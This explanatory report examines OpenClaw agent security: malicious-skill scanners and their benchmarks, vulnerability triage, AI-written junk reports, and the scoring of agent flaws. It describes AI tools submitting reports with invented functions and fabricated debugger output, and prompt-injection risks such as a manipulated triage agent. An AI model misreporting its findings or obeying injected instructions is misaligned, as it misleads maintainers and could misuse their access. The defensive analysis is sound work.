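ClawHub also states on its scan pages that ClawScan doesn't run the skills it reviews. ClawScan can therefore miss behaviour that appears only when an agent uses a skill. Koc and colleagues consider sandbox test runs the most accurate evidence, but their expense makes them hard to use across a whole registry. *SafeClawBench* tests agents in a similar way, with 436 adversarial tasks in isolated copies of a real agent platform.

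### How well do the scanners work?

A useful scanner has to find most malicious skills without flagging many harmless ones. Guo and colleagues built a large test to measure both. A language model generated malicious skills, and a coding agent ran each one in a sandbox while software recorded its files, processes and network connections. They kept the 3,214 skills that passed this check and added 703 from public sources and 27 from scanner developers' own tests. For comparison, they used 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they assumed to be harmless.

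The test covered nine scanners made for skills, some in more than one configuration. The best scanner reached an F1 score of 88.6 per cent. F1 combines the share of malicious skills a scanner finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The best scanner found 98.4 per cent of the skills with malicious code but did far worse on malicious instructions. Part of the difficulty is in defining a successful attack, since the test accepted an instruction-based skill even if the agent recognised the attack and refused. Some of these skills might therefore not have harmed a real user.

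The results depended heavily on which skills were tested. VirusTotal ranked near the bottom on the full collection but first on the skills from public sources alone. Most of those belonged to one cryptocurrency-theft campaign, which antivirus companies probably already knew. A registry that judged VirusTotal by its success against that campaign would overestimate how well it protects against new attacks.

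Guo and colleagues also tried eleven tools made for other purposes: five scanners for software packages and six defences against prompt injection. The tools that caught many malicious skills also raised many false alarms, and the worst of them flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills. Injection defences are poorly suited to this job because a skill consists largely of instructions to the model, so a defence that flags instructions will flag almost every skill.

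Results for the same scanner can differ greatly between tests. SkillFortify's developers report in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) that it caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. Simple pattern matching found all 250, and analyzing how information moves through a skill added none. The harmless skills were artificial, and the paper acknowledges that real ones would be a harder test. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) later independently tested SkillFortify and Cisco's scanner. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner again in November, on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

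| Scanner | Test | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify | Its developers' own | 92.6% | 0% |
| SkillFortify | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 55.3% | 42.1% |
| Cisco | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| Cisco | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco with a language model | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 85% | 67% |

The two results for Cisco's basic scanner may differ largely because the researchers set different thresholds for a warning. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, the typical malicious skill and the typical harmless one each produced a single alert. A threshold of one alert would therefore catch most malicious skills along with many harmless ones, while a higher threshold would leave most of both unflagged. The tests also used different skills, which may explain part of the gap. In the November test, the scanner found fewer malicious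 skills and flagged more harmless ones with a language model added.

*MaliciousSkillBench* also casts doubt on the idea that ClawHub's scanners disagree only because they look for different things. In its tests on skills from held-out sources, SkillSpector raised few false alarms but missed nearly all the malicious skills. An advisory tool can still help show what access a skill requests, but a lack of SkillSpector warnings is weak evidence that the skill is safe.

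Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, has the best published results. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that it scored above 0.98 F1 with the strongest language models, on 5,520 test cases drawn from 62,652 real skills. The same team released the scanner and the benchmark, so the result needs an independent test, especially after what happened with SkillFortify. OpenClaw has since added Tencent's scanner to ClawScan.

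Even a fairly accurate scanner would struggle with a registry where malicious skills are rare. If ClawHub's count of 206 malicious skills among 67,453 were correct, Cisco's basic scanner would catch about 188 of them and wrongly flag about 37,000 other skills at the error rates from the November test. At the rates from *MaliciousSkillBench*, it would wrongly flag about 270 but catch only 13. Moderators could check 270 warnings by hand, but most of the malicious skills would remain available.

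## Triage: deciding which reports are real

People who find a flaw in OpenClaw's own code report it to the maintainers, who have to deal with false alarms just as ClawHub's moderators do. Triage is the work of deciding which reports are real, and it comes down to four questions:

- Does the software behave as the report describes?
- Does a version that users can install behave that way?
- Does the behaviour let someone cross a boundary that the project promised to enforce?
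- Has anyone already reported it?

A report can fail triage for any one of these reasons. It may describe the code correctly but concern a change that never reached users. It may describe a fault that lets nobody do anything they couldn't already do, which makes it an ordinary bug. Or it may be correct but duplicate several earlier reports.

### OpenClaw's acceptance gate

OpenClaw's security policy asks researchers to answer most of these questions before they file. Besides the exact location of the faulty code, a researcher who wants a quick decision has to supply:

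- the version tested;
- a demonstration that works on the latest release or the current development code;
- evidence of harm that involves one of the documented trust boundaries;
- a statement that the report does not depend on hostile operators sharing one gateway;
- an explanation of why none of the policy's exclusions applies.

A report about an exposed password or key must also include proof that the credential belongs to OpenClaw or gives access to one of its systems. Maintainers may close a report that leaves out any required item.

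The policy also lists common reports that maintainers usually close without changing any code. Several apply a general security rule where it has no effect. For example, some complain that OpenClaw's local web page does not send HSTS, a header that tells browsers to use only encrypted connections. By default only programs on the same machine can reach that page, so the header would protect very little. Other reports cite files that no longer exist, or criticise signature checks for a kind of Discord message that OpenClaw does not use.

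The gate moves work from a few maintainers to a large number of researchers. That seems fair, but someone who notices a real flaw but can't write a demonstration may have their report closed. Steinberger seems to care most about the demonstration. In his post on OpenClaw's blog, he says he would rather read a "slightly broken report with a real reproduction" than a perfectly formatted one without substance.

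### Four grounds for closing a report

OpenClaw's repository also contains a skill for triage. It directs a coding agent to read a report, the security policy and the code in question, then recommend a decision and draft a reply for a maintainer to post. OpenClaw's instructions allow the agent to recommend closing a report only if:

- it duplicates an existing advisory or an issue that developers have already fixed;
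- the released software does not behave as the report claims;
- SECURITY.md puts the problem out of scope;
- developers fixed the flaw before any release contained it.

A report stays open as long as the latest release still has the flaw, even if developers have already fixed it on the main branch, where they collect finished changes.

These grounds for closing a report are narrower than the policy's. Under the policy, a maintainer could close an incomplete report about a real flaw, but an agent following its instructions would keep it open.

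The agent checks the report against the trust model first, because comparing a report with a list of exclusions is much quicker than investigating the code. If an attack requires something that only a trusted person has, such as write access to OpenClaw's configuration, the agent usually stops there. Otherwise, it looks through the release history for a version that contains the flaw, then examines whether the reported route gets past a boundary. Finally, it considers the remedy. If an extra protection would take away something users want, the agent has to say so before proposing it.

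The triage steps have the agent read the code but not run the researcher's demonstration. Reading is adequate when the code is simple. It is riskier for code like the command allowlist, where OpenClaw's own developers repeatedly misjudged how a shell would interpret a piece of text.

If the flaw is real but the reporter has exaggerated its impact, the agent keeps the report open and narrows the claim.

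The instructions do not mention that a report comes from a stranger and could contain a prompt injection. The maintainer reviews the reply, which gives some protection. But the agent needs a maintainer's GitHub access to read private advisories, so a manipulated agent could probably do more than draft a bad reply.

### An invented report

Suppose OpenClaw had a feature that posted the local weather forecast whenever someone in a chat sent the word "weather". A researcher finds that the feature also answers people who are not on the operator's allowlist, because it replies before the adapter checks the sender. The researcher files a report titled "Critical: remote control of the agent by anyone".

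The report names the function and the version, explains that the allowlist is a documented boundary, and includes steps to reproduce the test. A maintainer follows the steps from an unlisted account and receives a forecast, so the reported behaviour is real.

The triager next checks the report against the trust model. The sender was a stranger and needed no trusted access, so no exclusion applies. If the researcher had used an approved account, the triager would have rejected the report at this step, because approved senders are allowed to ask about the weather.

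The maintainer then finds that a developer fixed the mistake on the main branch yesterday. The report stays open because the latest release still answers strangers. If developers had added the weather feature after that release, no user would have had the flaw, and the maintainer could close the report.

The claimed impact is wrong, though. The stranger receives one ready-made message, and the request never reaches the model, so the stranger can't give the agent orders or use its tools. The forecast does reveal the operator's town, which is a small but real leak, so the maintainer keeps the report open and changes its description from remote control to location disclosure.

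A search for duplicates turns up an old advisory about a missing sender check in the Slack adapter. It isn't a duplicate, because it describes the same kind of mistake in different code. If two people had reported the same problem in the weather feature, the maintainers would normally have kept the first good report and closed the other.

Removing the forecast or checking the sender first would solve the problem, but checking the sender keeps the feature. OpenClaw's instructions favour that approach. The maintainers can publish a modest advisory once a release contains the fix.

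### The record for January to April 2026

Steinberger's post gives the number of reports from 10 January to 30 April 2026 and what became of them. The table adds the figures for reports with lower severity labels, which follow from his totals:

| | Labelled critical | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 109 | 1,200 | 1,309 |
| Published | 14 | 521 | 535 |
| Closed as invalid | 95 | 651 | 746 |
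| Neither | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Share closed as invalid | 87% | 54% | 57% |

An average of about twelve reports arrived each day over the 111-day period. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to receive two or three a week, and says each report takes two to eight hours of work. At that rate, OpenClaw's reports would have occupied between three and twelve people working eight hours a day, weekends included. The real burden was probably smaller, since maintainers can dismiss some reports quickly, but most of OpenClaw's maintainers also have other jobs.

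Steinberger concludes that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. His figures support this for critical reports compared with the rest. Exaggeration is common in other projects too. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over networks. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he writes that researchers almost never understate a problem, and that his team could quickly place more than 90 per cent of recent years' submissions below "high" severity.

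Still, 87 per cent may overstate the difference. The post uses the labels GitHub showed at the time, and maintainers who accept a real flaw sometimes lower its severity, so it no longer counts as critical. They have little reason to correct the label on a report they reject.

The more serious limitation is that all these figures record the maintainers' own decisions, so they can't be used to identify real flaws that a maintainer closed by mistake. Steinberger doesn't break down the 746 by reason, so some may be duplicates of genuine reports. An independent reviewer could estimate the error rate by checking a sample of the closed reports, but rejected drafts normally stay private.

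New reports had dropped significantly by the end of April. Steinberger credits the hardening of the software, but a policy that stated what maintainers would reject may also have discouraged people from filing.

### Cheap reports and the credit for a CVE

Before language models, writing a plausible vulnerability report took time and some knowledge of the code, which limited how many arrived. Now anyone can have an agent search a project and submit whatever it finds. Robinson told Axios that many people who submit reports can no longer answer basic questions about their findings.

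curl became the best-known casualty. Slides from a talk in October, Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), dissect one AI-written report in which the faulty function did not exist, the crash never happened and the debugger output was made up. curl had run a programme that paid for valid reports since April 2019, according to daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), and ended it on 31 January 2026. Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the previous year's reports had been legitimate. After a month's break, curl resumed taking reports through HackerOne, a platform for handling them, but without paying.

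Recognition probably explains much of the flood of reports to OpenClaw, since the project has no budget to pay for them. Published advisories usually credit the finder, and Steinberger describes every CVE against OpenClaw as "a career trophy". He wants people to get more credit for fixing a flaw than for filing "the scariest GHSA title".

The same behaviour appeared in ordinary code contributions. Vincent Koc, the OpenClaw Foundation's chief architect, told GitHub that people copied other contributors' proposed changes to collect the merged-work badges that the maintainers had been using as a sign of trust. The maintainers now look for evidence of thought instead, such as test results, screenshots and the contributor's conversation with the coding agent.

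The reports have since improved. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds curl had recently received involved AI to some extent. Ending the payments may have helped, but the models also got much better. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found fewer than 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and more than 85 per cent in 2026.

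Better reports have not made triage easier. A maintainer can reject a report about a nonexistent function in minutes, but a correct description of an obscure fault may take hours or days to assess. curl received about ten new reports a day for several days in October, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The project responded by asking people to file low- and medium-severity reports publicly, so more people could help assess them. Stenberg acknowledges that this spreads the work without reducing it.

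OpenClaw's figures end in the middle of this change, so 57 per cent may not describe the reports it receives today. Producing a demonstration once took reporters real effort, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". Asking for one at the acceptance gate still exposes false claims, but it no longer does much to limit the number of reports. The question of boundaries is harder, and Stenberg says AI tools still answer it poorly, as human reporters do.

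### AISLE's findings

AI was also finding real flaws in OpenClaw while the worst of the junk reports were arriving. AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, accounted for 15 of the project's first 73 published advisories, according to Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. Of those 15, one was critical, nine were high and five were moderate in severity.

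The critical flaw, scored 9.4 out of 10, was in the voice-call plugin. Its allowlist compared only the end of a caller's number and also accepted callers without a number, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools. AISLE's list also includes the display-name flaw in the Nextcloud Talk adapter. Most of the 15 flaws were mistakes in checks on who may reach the agent or what it may do. The project had patched them all by the time Fort wrote about them in February.

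A maintainer who discarded every AI-generated report would therefore have lost about a fifth of the valid ones from that period. AISLE's record at curl is even longer. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits the company with finding 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person, and praises the skilled people who back up its findings.

Fort, who co-founded AISLE, doesn't say how many candidates its system produced or how many reports OpenClaw rejected, so the 15 show that AI can find serious flaws in agent software, but not how often its reports are right. His article also ranks the people and companies credited on OpenClaw's advisories, which is the kind of competition Steinberger complains about. That competition can also do some good. Koc, whose account placed second with nine advisories, told GitHub that he had turned to security to get Steinberger's attention.

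### Who should check AI findings?

Checking an AI scanner's findings can cost far more than the scan. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which scanning a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have cost about $128,000 in engineers' time.

Patch the Planet and OSS Scanner, two programmes for open-source projects, assign triage to different people. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (June 2026) announced a joint effort with Trail of Bits, a security company that has also audited OpenClaw. Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to search for flaws. Before a maintainer sees a finding, the engineers reproduce the evidence, compare it with the project's documentation and threat model, remove duplicates and reassess the severity. They also write patches, while the maintainers decide what to accept and how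 to handle disclosure.

The first week covered 19 projects, including curl and Python. It produced 51 public issues and 64 proposed code changes, 37 of which the projects had already merged, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*. Other findings went through private channels. The engineers reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python networking library, and its maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. These results suggest that maintainers can act quickly on well-checked reports, though the counts include new tests and ordinary improvements as well as security fixes.

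The drawback is that this takes a lot of expert labour. Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to the initial effort, and few projects could pay for that themselves. Neither company has published how many findings the engineers rejected, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models still produce many false positives.

Anthropic ran into the same limit. By early October, its models had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Anthropic then launched OSS Scanner, which sends findings directly to projects that sign up, without human review.

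Projects can tell Anthropic's scanner which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports or leave the service. Unreviewed findings have no mandatory 90-day disclosure deadline, according to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026). According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is intended for established projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It therefore offers little to projects that are already overwhelmed.

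Review also takes time, and other people may report the same flaws in the meantime. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks the public record of Anthropic's findings. The number marked as duplicates rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in early November, which VulnCheck attributes to findings waiting too long. If so, that is a reason to send reports sooner. But VulnCheck also criticises OSS Scanner for leaving the checking to maintainers, and curl's experience shows how much work that can be.

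curl joined OSS Scanner at the end of October, and on 5 November it received a single email listing 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports what the maintainers decided about the 45:

| Decision | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

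The completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The other suggested patches were sometimes almost right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Almost two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed. Stenberg welcomed the help improving curl, but wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

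Patch the Planet is better for maintainers who are short of time, because someone else answers the questions about boundaries and duplicates. OSS Scanner can reach more projects sooner, and it suits teams that want to know about ordinary bugs too. No one has published comparable results for both programmes at the same project, so the number of useful fixes each produces per hour of human work is unknown.

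### How accurate is AI triage?

The published measurements mostly concern findings that AI produced, and they vary with the standard the reviewers applied:

| Reviewers | Findings | Judged genuine | Met a stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security firms engaged by Anthropic | 6,376 | 94% | Not given |
| Penetration testers, early OSS Scanner | 97 | 99% | 88% were new and fit to report |
| curl's maintainers | 45 | 91% | 11% were vulnerabilities |

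The first row comes from Anthropic (2026), whose dashboard for 2 November counts a finding as valid if the firm confirmed a real bug. This includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model. VulnCheck asks how the rate could rise while duplicates multiplied, and this definition explains much of the rise. Maintainers still have to read and close each duplicate, though.

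The penetration testers examined 97 findings from 48 projects, all rated high or critical. According to Pogorelec's article, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid.

By the loosest standard, all three groups got similar results, and curl's experience does not contradict Anthropic's 94 per cent. The maintainers accepted that 41 of the 45 findings identified real problems but disputed whether those problems were vulnerabilities.

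That makes curl's result the closest we have here to a measurement of AI triage. The scanner had already sorted its findings into vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs, and the maintainers accepted only 11 per cent of the findings labelled as vulnerabilities. They had not yet analysed those labelled as bugs, so nobody knows whether the scanner had also misclassified real vulnerabilities.

The figure may not apply to other projects. Experts have searched curl's code for years, so fewer serious flaws remain, and the maintainers had recently raised their standard for low-severity vulnerabilities. AI scanners also try combinations of options that real applications are unlikely to use. An agent such as OpenClaw is much newer, but it has more intentional features that look dangerous, and a scanner could easily report these as vulnerabilities too.

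AI models seem to triage reports better when given better instructions. Trail of Bits found that even simple AI tools detect duplicates well, especially if they compare the affected lines of code. Recognizing false positives and judging severity are harder, and without guidance the models tend to rate everything critical. One Python cryptography project's documentation greatly reduced false positives, and the most consistent results came from files listing which documents the model should consult. OpenClaw's triage skill similarly has the agent read SECURITY.md first. Trail of Bits gives no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

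OpenClaw has published no accuracy figures for its triage skill either, or for ClawSweeper, a separate tool that sorts ordinary issues and proposed code changes. The most useful figure would be the share of valid vulnerability reports that such a tool recommends closing, because a flaw whose report is wrongly closed may stay in the software until someone else finds it, while a false report that gets through takes up some of a maintainer's time. Until someone measures that rate, AI seems best suited to finding duplicates, checking release histories and drafting replies, with a maintainer making the final decision.

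## Severity and priority: deciding what to fix first

After triage removes the false reports, which include most of those labelled critical, maintainers must decide which real flaws to fix first. This order, called priority, depends on each flaw's severity, how many installations are exposed, how likely an attack is, and how much work or disruption the fix would cause. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, points out that a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks is less dangerous than one with a score of 6.5 that criminals are using in ransomware campaigns.

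Maintainers and operators may also rank the same flaw differently, because maintainers have to consider every installation and an operator protects only one. The flaw in OpenClaw's voice-call plugin that let anonymous callers reach the agent scored 9.4, but it didn't affect operators who had never installed the plugin.

### How CVSS produces a score

To calculate a CVSS base score, somebody answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a number. The current version is 4.0, but many records still carry a score from version 3.1, whose arithmetic is easier to follow. Version 3.1 has these inputs:

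- whether the attacker can strike over a network or needs to be closer to the machine;
- whether the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control (complexity);
- what privileges the attacker needs beforehand;
- whether another person has to do something, such as open a link;
- whether the harm spreads beyond the part of the system responsible for the flawed program (scope);
- how badly the attack affects confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning whether it exposes data, changes data or stops the system working.

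Each answer has a numerical weight. If the scope is unchanged, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × network access × complexity × privileges × user interaction

C, I and A stand for the three kinds of harm, and "high" harm has a weight of 0.56. A flaw that causes high harm of all three kinds has an impact of 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87. If the attack works over a network (0.85), has low complexity (0.77), and needs low privileges (0.62) and no user interaction (0.85), exploitability is about 2.84. Impact and exploitability add up to 8.71, which rounds up to a score of 8.8. If the attacker needs no privileges (0.85), exploitability rises to 3.89 and the score to 9.8.

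That one answer moves the flaw from "high" (7.0 to 8.9) to "critical" (9.0 and above). The answer is usually easy to find for a website with user accounts, but harder for a program that some people run alone, others share with a team, and a few leave open to the internet.

### The dispute over CVE-2026-33579

CVE-2026-33579 is a flaw in how OpenClaw approves new devices. A device can request limited or full rights, and the person approving it shouldn't be able to grant more rights than they have. GCVE's *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026) explains that the chat command for approvals did not pass the caller's rights to the central check. Someone who could pair devices but was not an administrator could therefore grant a device administrator rights. Version 2026.3.28 fixes the flaw.

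Steinberger explained in an online discussion, *OpenClaw privilege-escalation bug*, that the developers had already fixed the same problem in the gateway's main approval route, but that the chat command called the same approval function without passing it the caller's rights. The function then allowed a request it should have refused.

The score changed twice in a week, although nothing about the flaw had changed. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) preserves the history of the version 3.1 ratings:

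| Rating | Privileges needed | Scope | Harm to availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March, first | None | Unchanged | High | 9.8 |
| 31 March, later | Low | Unchanged | None | 8.1 |
| 6 April | Low | Changed | High | 9.9 |

The first entry contradicted itself, because its version 4.0 rating already listed low privileges as a requirement for an attack. The official record, VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.28* (2026), now has the last rating in the table and a version 4.0 score of 9.4. A withdrawn duplicate, OSV's *GHSA-f275-5h5c-5wg5* (2026), still shows 9.8 with no privileges needed, so an operator who finds that page first will misjudge who could attack.

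"Low privileges" here means permission to pair devices and send commands. On a single-user installation, probably only the operator has it. In a team with limited roles, a colleague could have used the flaw to take full control. Steinberger wrote that OpenClaw's default settings stop unknown Telegram users before they reach the command, but that a sender the operator had already authorised could still reach it. He called the practical risk "very low", especially for people who use OpenClaw as a personal assistant. That seems fair for them, but less so for the teams that OpenClaw now supports.

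His critics argued that a gateway with no login gives pairing rights to anyone who connects, so "low privileges" amounts to none. If they are right, the base score is misleading for those installations. CVSS lets an operator recalculate a score for local conditions, but changing "low" to "none" only raises this one from 9.9 to the maximum of 10.0, even though the possible attackers now include everyone on the internet.

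The critics' evidence about how many gateways were open is weaker. They cited more than 135,000 exposed installations, 63 per cent of them without authentication, which would be about 85,000. The first figure came from a scan by the security company SecurityScorecard, although one participant dismissed it as invented. The 63 per cent is harder to trace. Another participant tried to verify the numbers and could not, and the Reddit post that started the argument was later removed.

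Even if the percentage was right, an operator with an open gateway should have started by adding a login. Updating OpenClaw would have fixed CVE-2026-33579 but left strangers with whatever rights the gateway gave them. A team that already had proper logins should have updated first.

### Likelihood, known attacks and decision trees

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days, as GitHub (2024) explained when it added EPSS to its advisory database. The CVSS base score does not estimate this. EPSS also gives each vulnerability a percentile, which ranks it against the others. A vulnerability at the 95th percentile, for example, is rated more likely to be exploited than 95 per cent of the others.

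Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced that version 5 of EPSS would be released on 15 June 2026 and reported a 23 per cent improvement over the previous version. The company's team helped create EPSS, so the figure is the developers' own assessment.

CVELogic's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) gives the device-approval flaw an EPSS score of 0.01 per cent, an estimate of how likely it is to be exploited. In an early snapshot, Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-33579* placed it at about the first percentile, so nearly every other known vulnerability seemed more likely to be exploited. The flaw was also among the most severe in the CVE catalogue. Both ratings can be right, because only someone with existing access could use it.

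A flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows, had almost the same severity but a very different estimated chance of exploitation. Thrunt's *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability* (2026) lists CVE-2026-33017 with a CVSS score of 9.8 and, on 8 June, an EPSS score of 24.7 per cent. That EPSS score was at the 96th percentile, so the percentile alone can make exploitation seem more likely than the score indicates.

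By then the forecast was also out of date because attackers had already exploited the flaw. The American cybersecurity agency CISA records such flaws in its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV). American federal agencies must fix the listed flaws by set deadlines, and CISA advises other organisations to use the list as one input when they set priorities. A flaw's EPSS score hardly matters once the flaw is in KEV.

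Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the single number with a decision tree. In its 2026 records, CISA uses version 2.0.3 and answers three questions: whether anyone has exploited the flaw or published a demonstration, whether attackers could automate the attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control of the software. An organisation then assesses how much its work and people's well-being depend on that software. In CISA's version of the tree, the answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from monitoring the flaw to acting as soon as possible.

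CISA's answers for three OpenClaw flaws differ in ways that a severity score would hide:

| Flaw | Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33579, device approval | None | No | Total |
| CVE-2026-53838, device reconnection | None | Yes | Total |
| Path flaw in the Canvas feature | Demonstration exists | No | Partial |

The second flaw let a paired device reconnect with broader rights than the operator had granted, according to GCVE (2026). The third, which GCVE lists with a CVSS score of 6.5, let an authenticated attacker read files. Someone had already shown how to exploit it, so a maintainer could reasonably fix it before a more severe flaw that nobody had reproduced.

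These answers can also be wrong. CISA first marked CVE-2026-33579 as automatable and changed the answer two days after publication. But a reader can see which answer changed and why it matters, which is harder when a severity score changes from 8.1 to 9.9.

### Why agents are hard to score

The damage from a flaw in an agent depends on what the operator has connected to it, whereas a flaw in a word processor does similar damage on most computers. The same OpenClaw flaw might expose an empty test machine in one installation and a company's email in another. This variation probably explains much of the disagreement over severity scores for agent flaws.

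CVSS 4.0 partly addresses the problem by separating harm to the vulnerable system from harm to other systems. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, advises scorers to count every system that a compromised agent could reach through its tools and its contacts with other agents. That advice makes sense for one known installation, but someone writing a public advisory has to guess which systems an agent could reach, and the guess can affect the score. The version 4.0 score for CVE-2026-33579 rose from 8.6 to 9.4 when VulnCheck changed its ratings for availability and for harm to other systems from "none" to "high".

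A model's behaviour adds a different uncertainty. Most software flaws can be exploited every time under the right conditions, but a prompt injection may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If an injected email works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends ten emails has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and 44 emails raise the chance to 99 per cent. The CVSS base score has no input for this success rate. The rate may change when the operator switches models, even if OpenClaw's code stays the same.

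OWASP is developing a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. It takes the CVSS 4.0 score as a minimum and adds to it according to ten characteristics of the agent:

- how freely it acts without human approval;
- how powerful its tools are;
- whether ordinary language controls those tools;
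- how much it relies on information about its surroundings;
- how unpredictable its behaviour is;
- how hard its decisions are to trace;
- how long it remembers things;
- whether it can change identity or role;
- how much it works with other agents;
- whether it can modify itself.

Each characteristic scores 0, 0.5 or 1. OpenClaw with its default settings would probably score 1 for autonomy, because it runs commands without asking. If a person had to approve every action, the score would be 0. OWASP gives the example of a database flaw that scores 8.0 in a simple reporting tool but would become critical in an agent that could read the database and email its contents to a competitor.

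AIVSS can therefore reflect an operator's precautions, which a CVSS base score leaves out. It is less useful to a maintainer deciding which of two flaws in the same agent to fix first, because most of the characteristics describe the agent and would be similar for both flaws.

The scores also look more precise than they are. OWASP warns against averaging them and advises users to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. Yet it treats the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful because those scores fall in different bands. That distinction is hard to justify when each characteristic is scored by rough judgement on a three-point scale.

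OWASP is also working with partners on an SSVC approach for agents, which may suit agents better. An operator can say whether an agent reads strangers' email or needs approval to send messages, but would struggle to turn those facts into a decimal score. *ASTELD* describes three conditions that make prompt injection especially dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with outside services. An operator can check for all three in a few minutes. Removing any one of them may lower the risk from several flaws, including undiscovered ones.

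### Counting exposed installations

Priority also depends on how many installations attackers can reach, meaning how many answer connections from the internet. Several companies have scanned the internet for OpenClaw, and their totals range from about 20,000 to half a million. A reachable installation is vulnerable only if it runs an affected version with the settings the flaw requires, and exploited only if someone has successfully attacked it.

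Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* explains its method most clearly. The company, which maintains a searchable index of internet-connected systems, searched for control page titles that used the agent's two earlier names. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports that Bitsight, which rates companies' security, counted installations over almost two weeks. SecurityScorecard's larger total appears in Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026).

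Two later totals were even larger. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public "watchboard" that lists individual installations. Claw Times summarises an interview in which Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a live Censys search at a conference.

| Scan | Date in 2026 | Total | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages with either of two titles |
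| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Installations seen during the period |
| SecurityScorecard | By 12 February | Over 135,000 | Installations facing the internet |
| Watchboard | Not dated | Over 250,586 | Entries in a public list |
| Maor's Censys search | March | About 500,000 | Results of one live search |

These figures don't form a growth curve because they were counted differently. A count over two weeks can include installations that were online for only a day, while a count on one date misses those that were switched off. Censys's search could also have missed installations that operators reached through a private tunnel, and pages that already used the name OpenClaw, which the project had adopted two days earlier.

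SecurityScorecard's total is the hardest to interpret. Constantinescu notes that it was a sharp jump from counts reported the same day, and Penligent, a security company, compares the figure of about 40,000 in early coverage with a live dashboard count that later passed 220,000. Some of the increase was probably real, since OpenClaw was spreading quickly. But the number of installations is unlikely to have tripled within hours, so much of the same-day jump probably came from how SecurityScorecard collected or added up its results.

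The watchboard records whether each installation is active, so its total may include inactive ones. Maor's result is also hard to reconcile with a stricter Censys count, which reportedly confirmed about 63,000 live installations on 31 March by checking for signs of the running application. A broad search may find many pages or addresses for one installation, or pages that only resemble OpenClaw. The stricter count is probably a better estimate of how many installations were directly reachable at that time, though it would still miss those behind tunnels.

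Penligent advises readers to assume that their organisation may have an exposed installation, rather than argue over whether there are 40,000 or 220,000 of them. That is good advice for a company checking its network, but anyone estimating the total danger still needs to know what the number includes.

Most of the installations that Censys found in January were reachable but required a token to use. Many were probably vulnerable anyway. HEAL Security reports SecurityScorecard's finding that 78 per cent of exposed installations still ran versions with the old names, even though version 2026.1.29 had fixed three serious flaws.

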